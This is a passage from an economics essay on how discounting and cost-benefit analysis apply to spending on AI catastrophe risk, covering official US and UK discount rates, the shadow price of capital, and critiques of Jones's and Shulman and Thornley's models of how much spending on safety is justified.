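
A person's willingness to pay is the most she would pay to avoid a risk, and her willingness to accept is the least she would take to bear it. Her wealth limits what she can pay but not what she may demand. Samida and Weisbach suspect that the gap between the two explains some of the hostility to discounting. In Cowen and Parfit's example, a woman dies because of Cleopatra's dessert. She would probably accept no sum in exchange for certain death, and the same would be true if Cleopatra had lived last week.

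The size of the gap depends on the size of the risk. Write p for an immediate risk of death and, as before, u(c) for the wellbeing from a year's consumption of c. The most a person would pay each year, x, and the least she would accept each year, y, are the amounts that satisfy

u(c − x) = (1 − p) · u(c) and (1 − p) · u(c + y) = u(c)

The table uses Jones's formula for wellbeing with the same values as before. It adds up the payments over 40 remaining years, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9.6 million.

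| Risk of death | Most she would pay to avoid it | Least she would accept to bear it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $9,560 | $9,650 |
| 1% | $92,000 | $102,000 |
| 10% | $653,000 | $2 million |
| 20% | $975,000 | $24 million |
| 25% | $1.08 million | No sum is enough |

In this formula, unlimited wealth raises wellbeing from 6 to at most 8, and a 25% chance of death brings it back to 6, so no payment can make up for a larger risk. The limit would differ under other formulas. The calculation also leaves out a pattern found in surveys, where people tend to demand several times as much to accept a loss as they would pay to avoid it, even when little is at stake.

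For the 0.1-point cut in the running example, the two measures differ by about 1%, so it hardly matters which one an analyst uses. For a 10% risk they differ by a factor of three, and the result can depend on who has the right to decide. Suppose a company's AI project would impose a 10% risk of death on everyone and is worth $1 million per person to the people who profit from it. If the public has a right to be free of the risk, the company must offer each person $2 million, which it can't afford, so the project stops. If the company has a right to proceed, the public must pay it $1 million per person to stop, but people will pay only $653,000, so the project goes ahead.

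Anyone who does a cost-benefit analysis of large AI risks therefore takes a position on rights, even if they don't mention it. Valuing safety at willingness to pay assumes that developers are free to impose the risk. But the law usually doesn't leave people free to put strangers in serious danger. A driver, for example, can't demand that pedestrians pay him not to drive through a crowd. That is a good reason to use willingness to accept for the larger risks. A later generation can't negotiate, so present people have to decide for it whether it is entitled to inherit a world without the danger or must, in effect, buy one.

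### Sending the bill to later people

Later people can also compensate present ones. The labour and equipment used for safety in 2026 have to come from 2026, but present people can maintain their consumption by investing less in other things. They then leave their successors a safer world with fewer factories and roads. Parents can do this by leaving smaller bequests, and a government can do it by borrowing. Savers who buy its bonds have less to invest in companies, and later taxpayers repay the debt.

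Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, recommend this approach for climate change. People who emit greenhouse gases impose costs on others without paying for them, and the resulting waste is so large that ending it could leave everyone better off. Broome and Foley would shift resources from conventional investment to cutting emissions, partly financed by very long-term loans, so that no one has to make a sacrifice. They warn that governments may still lose this surplus by failing to agree on how to divide it. Rezai, Foley and Taylor (2016), in *Global Warming and Economic Externalities*, also find that mitigation paid for out of conventional investment can benefit both current and future generations. They argue that because the economy starts out inefficient, correcting it has no real opportunity cost.

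Living people already gain from the $1,000 purchase, so borrowing the money for it would only make later people poorer.

Borrowing matters when safety costs more than it is worth to the living. Suppose the same 0.1-point cut costs $15,000 per person but is worth only $10,000 to each living person. If each pays $9,000 and the government borrows the other $6,000, the living come out ahead, provided that people born after the danger has passed repay the loan. At 3% interest, the $6,000 grows to about $26,300 after 50 years.

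Whether those later people also gain depends on whether coming into existence can benefit someone, which the compensation test could not settle. The programme raises their chance of existing by 0.1 percentage points. Jones values a new life at about $20 million. If that value rises by 2% a year with incomes, as assumed here, the added chance is worth about $54,000 by then, roughly twice the $26,300 debt that each person inherits. If coming into existence benefits nobody, the added chance is worth nothing and the later generation inherits the debt without receiving anything in return, so the programme is not a gain for everyone.

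Climate policy is an easier case because later people will exist with or without it and will enjoy the milder climate. AI catastrophes that leave survivors are similar. If a government borrows $100 per person at 3%, the debt grows to about $438 per person after 50 years. If the money cuts the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, later people gain on average as long as the catastrophe would cost each of them more than $438,000. With 2% growth, that is about four years of their consumption, and a collapse that lasted a decade or more could easily cost that much. If the government borrowed $6,000 per person for the same reduction in risk, the catastrophe would have to cost each of them more than $26 million, and it is hard to believe that survivors would lose that much.

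Broome and Foley intend the money to come out of other investment, and the arrangement fails if it doesn't. A government that borrows for safety and also cuts taxes may raise consumption today by more than the safety programme requires, and later people pay for both. Kaplow notes that private transfers between generations can change the effect of public ones. Parents who expect the debt may leave larger bequests to help their children repay it, in which case the present generation bears the cost.

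Critics also dispute whether such borrowing would be fair. Lawlor's *The Absurdity of Economists' Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change* rejects the approach, and Corvino's *Carbon Pricing and Intergenerational Fairness* (2024) describes a debate over whether future people should have to compensate present ones for acting. If later people are entitled to a world without the added danger, borrowing makes them pay for something that was already theirs. This objection is weaker if growth makes them much richer than their ancestors, and weaker still if present people would otherwise do nothing. In one respect it is stronger for AI than for climate change, because much of the danger threatens the people who would be borrowing. They would have good reason to pay for much of the protection even if they had no descendants.

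## Returns on capital, reinvested benefits and official discount rates

When a government borrows to pay for safety, some of the money comes out of investments that would have earned a return. An analyst has to account for the lost return, either by discounting all costs and benefits at the rate that investments earn, which is why American agencies use 7%, or by adding the lost return to the cost and discounting the benefits at a lower rate. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions when the benefit is a life saved.

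### The opportunity-cost argument

The higher rate rests on the same argument as the compensation fund, that a project is a waste if the same money would earn more elsewhere. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, gives this as one of economists' standard reasons for discounting, and notes that the typical project is something like a dam or a bus line, with costs and benefits in dollars. Discounting at the return on investment is called the social opportunity cost approach. The Ramsey rule belongs to the rival social time preference approach, which starts from how much a later benefit is worth to people.

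Cowen and Parfit object that the opportunity-cost argument covers only benefits that people can reinvest. Parfit imagines an airport that would destroy beautiful countryside people would otherwise enjoy every year. Discounting makes their enjoyment in later years count for much less than their enjoyment next year, but nobody can invest next year's enjoyment to get more of it later. He makes the same point about harms that people simply suffer, such as a genetic deformity.

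Health economists have a similar debate. Hayden Holmes, a director of York Health Economics Consortium, says in the consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* (2026) that people can't save health as they can money. But he says they do make trade-offs over time when they choose between whole health profiles, and many would accept slightly worse health now for better health later. This is evidence about time preference, but it doesn't show that a year of health can be invested at a 7% return.

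A worked example from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, shows the problem with ignoring whether benefits can be reinvested. A project costs $1 billion and later produces $2 billion in cash and $2 billion worth of lives saved. Discounted at the return on capital, the benefits total $926 million, so the project fails. This method gives the cash and the lives saved the same present value, even though the cash could earn interest and later buy more than $2 billion worth of health, while the lives saved could not.

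Money spent on a project could have earned a return elsewhere, whatever form the project's benefit takes. If $1,000 for safety comes out of a factory's budget, society loses what the factory would have produced with it. Cowen and Parfit's objection is therefore a reason to count the return on capital as part of the project's cost instead of including it in the discount rate.

### The shadow price of capital

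The shadow price of capital is the value, in consumption, of one dollar of displaced investment. In the simplest case, a dollar invested at 7% pays seven cents a year for ever, and people consume the seven cents as they arrive. If R is the return on the investment and r is the discount rate for consumption, the payments are worth

R/(1 + r) + R/(1 + r)² + … = R/r

With R at 7% and r at 3%, taking a dollar out of investment costs society as much as taking 0.07/0.03, or $2.33, out of consumption.

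If the whole $1,000 in the running example comes out of investment, its cost rises to $2,333. The benefit, discounted at 3%, is $7,441, so the purchase still passes the cost-benefit test. In practice, households would cover part of the cost by consuming less. If only a fifth of the money comes out of investment, the cost is $800 plus $200 × 2.33, or about $1,267.

The figure of 2.33 depends on the simplifying assumptions that people never reinvest the returns and that the investment never wears out. If people reinvest a share s of the returns, the investment grows at rate sR and the shadow price becomes (1 − s)R/(r − sR). If the investment wears out at 10% a year and nobody replaces it, it has to pay 17% on its remaining value to earn 7% after depreciation, and the shadow price is 0.17/0.13, or about 1.31.

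| What happens to the displaced investment | Shadow price | Cost of the $1,000 purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It wears out at 10% a year | 1.31 | $1,308 |
| It lasts for ever and people consume all the returns | 2.33 | $2,333 |
| It lasts for ever and people reinvest 20% of the returns | 3.50 | $3,500 |
| It lasts for ever and people reinvest 40% of the returns | 21 | $21,000 |

The purchase fails only in the last row. The investment there grows at 2.8% a year, which is almost the discount rate, so distant returns make up most of the total. With a discount rate of 1.4%, like Stern's, reinvesting 20% of the returns is enough to make the shadow price infinite. Someone who gives the far future a lot of weight should therefore care more about both the lives a safety programme protects and the investment it displaces.

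The shadow price also changes the result of the Mercatus Center's example, whose figures match a 5% return over 30 years. If people consume the returns and the discount rate for consumption is 3%, the shadow price is 1.67, so the $1 billion cost becomes $1.67 billion. The lives saved are worth $824 million today. The cash is worth 1.67 times as much, or $1.37 billion, because people can reinvest it. The benefits total about $2.2 billion, which exceeds the adjusted cost, so the project passes.

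A rate of 7% may overstate what society loses when safety spending displaces investment. Part of the return on private investment compensates investors for risk, so the full return isn't a fair comparison for a benefit that doesn't rise and fall with the economy. Some of the money may also come from foreign savers, in which case domestic investment falls by less. And if the money would otherwise have been spent on the AI race, as Gilson suggests, it displaces investment in AI, and private returns on AI leave out any harm to other people, including the danger the safety spending is meant to reduce.

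### Safety knowledge as a lasting stock

A life saved can't be reinvested, but safety research also produces knowledge, which can last for years and help researchers discover more. In this respect it is a capital-like benefit. Suppose a piece of research gives a benefit worth b in its first year, and the benefit then shrinks by a fraction d each year as the methods become obsolete. Its present value is

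b/(1 + r) + b(1 − d)/(1 + r)² + … = b/(r + d)

The table shows how many times the first year's benefit the research is worth in total.

| Yearly decay (d) | r = 2% | r = 3% | r = 7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 33 | 14 |
| 5% | 14 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

If the knowledge produced by safety spending lasts forever, raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% cuts its present value by 71%. If half of what remains becomes useless each year, the same change cuts it by only 9%. People who expect AI systems to change so fast that today's methods soon stop working therefore have little reason to argue about the discount rate.

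Suppose the $1,000 per person pays for research that lowers each person's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points in the first year. At a VSL of $10 million, that reduction is worth $1,000 per person. At a 2% discount rate, the research is worth about $14,300 per person if its effect decays by 5% a year and $1,900 if it decays by 50%. To break even, it has to lower the first year's risk by 0.0007 percentage points at 5% decay and 0.0052 at 50%.

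If existing knowledge also produces new knowledge at a yearly rate k, the total becomes b/(r + d − k). With r at 2%, d at 5% and k at 3%, the total is 25 times the first year's benefit instead of 14. This is the closest safety work comes to reinvesting its returns, so the opportunity-cost argument has less force against it.

Research in other fields can be very valuable for the same reason. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) counts the lasting effects of science on incomes and health. In its preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. That estimate excludes the chance that science helps someone cause a catastrophe, which most of the report is about. Because the figure is an average for all science, it is weak evidence about the value of AI safety research,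 but it shows how much lasting benefits can add.

Some AI safety methods have remained useful as models improved. In 2017, researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. Developers later used the same basic method to train far more capable chatbots, which suggests a low rate of decay. Tests tend to lose their value faster. Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer helps developers tell safer models from more dangerous ones. A defence against one way of manipulating a model may also fail against the next. Rates of decay probably differ so much between kinds of safety work that a single value of d for the whole field would mean little.

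Safety methods that stay in use for a long time can also do harm for a long time. Training on human preferences made chatbots both better behaved and more useful, which helped attract money to AI development. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 warning that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". If research that improves safety also speeds up the arrival of more dangerous systems, the analyst has to subtract that harm from b, and the harm may decay more slowly than the benefit.

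### Spending now or later

The return on capital also gives a funder a reason to wait. The health economists Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin pointed out in 1983 that analysts who discount money but not lives can always improve a plan by postponing it. If $1 million saves one life today, it becomes $1.97 million after ten years at 7% and saves nearly two. Waiting another ten years is better still, and the same reasoning applies at every later date, so the money is never spent and no one is saved. Keeler and Cretin took this as a reason to discount lives and money at the same rate. But the puzzle arises only if it will still be possible to save lives later at the same cost. If a danger will arrive in ten years, money to prevent it has to be spent before then.

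With a known deadline, a funder can simply compare spending the $1,000 now with investing it at 7% and spending $1,838 after nine years. Waiting is better only if a dollar spent in the ninth year buys at least 54% as much safety as a dollar spent now. That might be true of security guards, but it's less likely for research, because people need years to train and some experiments can't start until others have finished.

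Ord discussed this choice in a 2014 essay on when to work on existential risks. Later work is better informed, since people see a danger more clearly as it approaches, and early work may turn out to address the wrong problem. But a field's direction is easier to change early on, and early work can also attract more people and improve their skills, so that more and better work is done later. These considerations favour building up a field early and working on the details of particular systems once those systems exist.

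Trammell makes a more general case for waiting. Most governments and donors are impatient, so they spend sooner than someone who cares equally about present and future people would like. A patient donor can compensate by investing while others spend and giving more later, once the money has grown.

An uncertain deadline weakens the case for waiting. If there is a 10% chance each year that the danger arrives and unspent money becomes useless, a donor earning a 7% return still loses nearly 4% a year on average, because 1.07 × 0.9 is 0.963. Trammell's argument for patience is stronger for problems that could last for centuries, and for AI if the hazard continues long after the first dangerous systems appear.

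### American rates

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets American discount rates in two documents. Circular A-4 covers regulations, such as a rule requiring developers to test their models, and Circular A-94 covers federal programmes, such as grants for safety research.

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, agencies report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate represents how consumers trade present against future consumption, and OMB estimated it from the real return on long-term government bonds. The 7% rate applies to rules that mainly displace investment. If a rule displaces a little investment and saves many lives, the range produced by the two rates doesn't accurately reflect either effect. Agencies may add a calculation at a lower, positive rate when a rule has important effects on later generations.

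OMB replaced this version in November 2023 with one that set the default rate at 2%. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, OMB estimated the rate almost as it had in 2003, but with newer data. The firm reports only two changes in method, a better data series and a different inflation index, and says both raised the estimate. The drop from 3% to 2% therefore came from lower interest rates and did not require OMB to take a new position on what people owe to later generations.

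The discount rate in OMB's 2023 guidance declines to about 1.1% for the most distant effects, because uncertainty about future rates lowers the effective rate over long horizons. OMB also dropped the 7% rate and told agencies to account for displaced investment with a shadow price of capital. These changes suit AI safety spending because analysts can count the returns lost on displaced investment without discounting future lives at 7%.

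*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025. OMB rescinded it a month later, after President Trump ordered the agency to restore the 2003 version. EDGI, a group that campaigns for public access to environmental data, says in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that experts questioned the reversal under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which governs OMB's guidance.

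OMB also reversed its rules for federal programmes in April 2025, when *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the 2023 circular and reinstated the 1992 version, which uses 7% for most cost-benefit analysis. The 1992 circular describes the shadow price of capital as the better method in principle, but an agency needs OMB's agreement to use it instead of the 7% rate. A federal grant for AI safety research is therefore evaluated at 7% by default, while a regulation that protects the same people is evaluated at both 3% and 7%.

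### The British rate

Britain based its discount rate on the opportunity cost of capital until 2003, when it switched to social time preference and lowered the rate from 6% to 3.5%. The rate falls to 3% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that, and since 2018 HM Treasury has limited calculations to 125 years. For a benefit that stays the same every year for ever, this limit excludes only about 3.5% of the present value, because discounting greatly reduces the value of benefits that far in the future.

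In a 2025 review of the Green Book, several groups complained that the discount rate is too high and "unfairly undermines" projects whose benefits come far in the future, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury appoints academics for Green Book discount-rate review*. The Treasury then commissioned Freeman and Groom to review the rate. CETEx urged keeping the time-preference approach in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, and Freeman and Groom agreed, though they also used market returns as a check.

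Their calculation starts with pure time preference of 0.5%, an η of 1.25 and growth of 1.5%. They then subtract 0.5% because the prospect of severe economic disasters makes people want to save more:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

Freeman and Groom round this to 2%, partly because British government bonds pay between 1.7% and 2.2% after inflation. At those rates, opportunity cost and time preference give nearly the same answer for a safe project. Much of the difference between 2% and America's 7% therefore comes from risk and taxes on capital, and not from how much the future matters. (The York Health Economics Consortium discussion contrasts the Treasury's rate with five-year bond yields of around 5%, but those yields include expected inflation.)

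They add a further 1% to reach 3%, because most public projects yield larger benefits when the economy does well, and a benefit is worth less to people who are already rich. The old rate also contained an extra 1%, which officially covered catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom found that it combined existential risk, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts.

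The new formula reverses the effect of disasters on the discount rate, mainly because it assumes that some people survive them. The old formula gave the future less weight when a catastrophe was possible, since people might not be there to enjoy it. Under the new one, a possible severe downturn makes the future count for more, because the survivors will be poorer and need the money.

Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of 1.5% for social insurance, their term for projects that pay off most in a crisis, such as pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks. Work to stop someone from using AI to design a virus would fit this definition well. Work to prevent extinction from powerful AI would fit less well, because the people it saves might live in a world that AI has made very rich.

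They exempt the largest projects from standard discount rates, including any that might change the economy's growth rate, and recommend that officials calculate the effects on wellbeing directly. They recommend the same for effects more than 125 years away. They also think officials should handle irreversible losses, "such as extinction or lock-in", by valuing the option to wait for better information. "Extinction" probably refers to species here, because the passage is about the environment, but the reasoning applies to any decision that people can't undo.

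The British government has adopted the main recommendation. Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September 2026 that the Treasury would lower the rate to 3% to give transport, housing and similar projects a "fairer hearing". The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the cut in the October Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

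The European Commission also recommends a 3% discount rate in its Better Regulation Toolbox, a manual for officials who write impact assessments. It previously recommended 4%.

The table applies these rates to the two benefits from the start, again holding the VSL fixed.

| Rule | $10,000 in 10 years | $10 million in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, 7% | $5,083 | $11,500 |
| UK until October 2026, 3.5% and falling | $7,089 | $508,000 |
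| US and European Commission, 3% | $7,441 | $520,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects, 3% and falling | $7,441 | $778,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, social insurance, 1.5% and falling | $8,617 | $3.4 million |

The $1,000 purchase passes under every rule. Moving from the standard British proposal to the social insurance rate more than quadruples the present value of the benefit a century away. How an official classifies an AI safety project could therefore matter more than the cut from 3.5% to 3%.

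### How impact assessments of AI rules treat catastrophe

A discount rate has no effect on harms that an assessment leaves out. The European Commission published an impact assessment in April 2021 with its proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The assessment estimated that the requirements would cost the supplier of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, around €6,000 to €7,000. It described the benefits, such as fewer injuries and fewer violations of fundamental rights, mostly in words. It gave no probability or money value for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

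This is partly because the 2021 proposal that the Commission assessed did not include the part of the law most relevant to catastrophe. The proposal was mainly about particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Parliament and the member states added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, including a duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable ones.

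When officials can't estimate a benefit, Circular A-4 recommends working out how large it would have to be to cover the cost. Suppose a rule costs $500 million and reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 450 million people in the EU ten years from now. At a VSL of $10 million and with no discounting, the rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in nine million. At a 3% discount rate it has to lower the chance by about one in 6.7 million, and at 7% by about one in 4.6 million.

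No one can tell whether a rule lowers the risk by one in nine million or by nothing, and almost any rule would pass if officials simply assumed a reduction of that size. If the rule delays useful AI systems, compliance may also be only a small part of its cost. Officials therefore have good reason to be careful with a break-even figure. But leaving catastrophe out of an assessment effectively values the protection at zero. A break-even figure would at least let readers judge whether the rule is likely to reduce the risk by that much.

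## How much spending is justified by the lives of people now alive

Two calculations put a monetary value on protection from catastrophe without counting benefits to future people, and so avoid most of the disputes about discounting. Jones asks what share of GDP Americans should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether a $400 billion package against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war passes the US government's cost-benefit test. Jones arrives at much larger sums, but his equations count only one year's cost for ten years of spending.

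### Jones's decision problem

Jones imagines a typical person with income y who spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. Extinction can happen once, after T years, with a probability δ(x) that falls as x rises. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth V, which she multiplies by a factor β because it comes later. She chooses x to make this as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

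Jones takes the development of AI as given. In an earlier model, he studied how much risk is worth taking for faster growth, as Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner did in theirs.

She should keep spending until the last dollar costs her as much wellbeing as it protects. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this means

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years, $10 million, divided by a year's consumption, $56,000, which is about 180. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious figure for effectiveness and 1% a reasonable one for the risk. Multiplying the three gives justified spending of 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8% of a year's consumption.

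Effectiveness changes as spending rises, so for his main results Jones assumes a curve:

δ = δ₀ · [(1 − φ) + φ · (1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove. Ts is total spending measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. At baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 0.5, and T is ten years. Jones summarizes this in slides from August 2025 by saying that spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

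Jones's adjustment for people being ten years older when the danger comes lowers the value of life from 180 to 135 years of consumption. Discounting by 1% a year for ten years reduces it to about 122. With η at 2, the best share of income then satisfies

2^(10s) = 4.23 · (1 − s)²

As spending increases, the left side rises because the easiest reductions in risk come first, and the right side falls because each further dollar is harder to give up. The two sides are equal when spending reaches 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

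| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP each year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
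| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

More effective spending doesn't always raise the optimal amount. If a year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk, people can stop sooner.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 13%.

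The discount factor of 0.99 a year has little effect because it applies only to the ten-year wait. The VSL already reflects how much people care about their own later years. Solving the equation with a factor of 0.99 gives 15.8% of GDP, compared with 16.9% without discounting and 13.6% with a factor of 0.97. A factor of 0.93, roughly the American 7% rate, gives 9.1%, which is still more than Jones gets by halving the risk.

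### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. This spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if the value of a statistical life is $10 million. On these numbers, people would pay about four times what the protection is worth to them.

The discrepancy arises because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption and lets safety spending build up over T years, but counts the wellbeing that people lose by consuming less, u(c), only once, as if the period lasted a single year. At the baseline figures, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, cuts risk by 0.25 points, which is worth $25,000. The first dollars spent return more than the average, but with Jones's adjustments for age and discounting, even they return only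 about 42 cents each.

Counting the cost in all ten years divides the 4.23 in the equation by ten, which has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The table compares the results.

| Case | Cost counted once, as in Jones's equations | Cost counted in all ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Risk of 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
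| Risk of 1%, with as many future people as present ones | 29.5% | 4.9% |

By a rough calculation, correcting the model would make the recommended spending zero in about five out of six of the main simulations, instead of one in three, and in about half of the simulations with a risk of up to 10%.

Jones's informal argument avoids this mistake. If people would each pay $100,000 to escape a 1% risk up to 20 years away, they could pay about 5% of GDP every year. But this is the most they should pay to remove the risk completely, and in the baseline no amount of spending removes more than half of it. In the version published by the University of Chicago Press, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, without placing any value on future generations. His equations support that conclusion only if the risk is well above 1% or safety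 spending works much better than he assumes.

The correction also changes the effect of counting future people. In Jones's own results, counting them roughly doubles the justified spending, which was already large. With the full cost included, counting them raises it from zero to 5% of GDP.

The $1,000 purchase in the running example still passes because it is assumed to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the first $1,000 per person would cut the risk by only about 0.004 percentage points, which is worth about $400 even before discounting.

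### How high the risk is

With the full cost counted, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero at a risk of 1% and 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5%, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of risk. The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. About 1,300 of the researchers answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

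These numbers aren't estimates of δ₀, because the question sets no deadline and Jones needs the risk over about ten years. If the 5% were spread evenly over a century, the risk would be about 0.5% a decade. The risk in the coming decade would be much higher if the danger is concentrated around the arrival of very capable systems. The question also includes disempowerment, which people might survive, while the VSL only prices deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for a version of the question limited to the next 100 years.

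Estimates from prominent individuals differ far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 10–20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and over 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and notes that they don't all mean the same thing by "doom". The 2026 study asked the audience at a public event at Harvard a question similar to the 2023 one, and the median answer beforehand was around 50%. People who choose to attend an event about existential risk don't represent other people well, but the result shows how much these estimates depend on who answers.

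In slides responding to Jones (*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*), the economist Danial Lashkari lists several biases that could distort the surveys, including question wording and people's tendency to overweight small probabilities. He also quotes critics of the 2023 survey. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that people already worried about existential risk funded it and worded its questions. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich would prefer a careful analysis of the risks to questions about how much people should worry.

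Researchers' median estimate of 5% is reason enough not to treat the risk as negligible. But it is too imprecise to choose between the rows of the table above, in which justified spending ranges from nothing to a sixth of national income.

### The $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They rely on Ord's estimates of the risk over the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these come to about 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

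They assume that their package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade, and value this cut in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's fewer than nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest VSL in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
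4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

The package costs at most $400 billion. About 80% of the years of life it would save belong to Americans already alive, and those years alone are worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only those people count. The full benefit would fall below the cost only if the discount rate exceeded 12%.

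Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions deliberately cautious. They prefer to assume a 0.5-point cut in risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, which raise the benefit to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The lower discount rate multiplies the benefit by about 1.5, the higher VSL by 1.7 and the larger cut in risk by five. As with the $1,000 purchase, the effectiveness of the spending matters much more than the discount rate.

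AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion of the package, about 3% of the total before Shulman and Thornley round it up. About $176 billion would extend a Biden administration plan for pandemic defence, and $122 billion would pay for a network that monitors waterways and sewage for new pathogens. The package as a whole could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

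They can also defend the pandemic spending without estimating the risk of unprecedented disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost. Pandemics on that scale have occurred roughly once a century, so analysts can base their estimates on past frequency, which they can't do for AI catastrophes.

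The AI part can still be tested separately. On the cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. That is about one seven-hundredth of the AI risk that Ord's figure implies for a decade. Many people who doubt that safety research can do much would still accept that it could reduce the risk by this amount.

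A package can also pass a cost-benefit test as a whole when some of its projects would fail it. The benefit in the main calculation is only 1.6 times the cost, so if a few projects produce most of the benefit, the rest probably cost more than they are worth. Shulman and Thornley explain why later projects achieve less. In a hypothetical example, safer laboratories and better monitoring would each halve the danger from engineered pathogens. The first to be introduced would reduce a 1% risk by half a percentage point, but the second would reduce it by only another quarter of a point. They respond that their assumptions are cautious. If the true benefit is 20 times the cost, most projects could fall well short of the average and still pass.

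### Smaller and poorer countries

The package is worth its cost to the United States partly because the country has so many people. Safety from a global catastrophe benefits everyone, but a national cost-benefit analysis usually counts only the country's own residents. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and its government values preventing a death at roughly £2 million. Under the same assumptions, the 0.1-point cut would be worth about $50 billion to Britain, an eighth of the package's cost. At the Treasury's new 3% rate, it would be worth just over $70 billion, still far below the package's cost.

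Shulman and Thornley reply that countries can share the cost. Their example is a $1 trillion project that is too expensive for America alone but worthwhile for a group of countries. This is right in principle, and Britain would gain from contributing up to $50 billion if others paid the rest. But each country would gain even more if the others paid for everything. The argument that present people's interests are enough is therefore strongest for large, rich countries and for projects cheap enough that one of them would pay alone.

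### What the money would achieve

Both calculations assume, rather than measure, how much safety spending reduces the risk. Jones says he chose his ranges because nobody knows the true values. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds that differ in everything people are uncertain about today. They judge that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds, which they call a low bar. This is a considered judgement by people who know the subject, but it isn't evidence that others could check.

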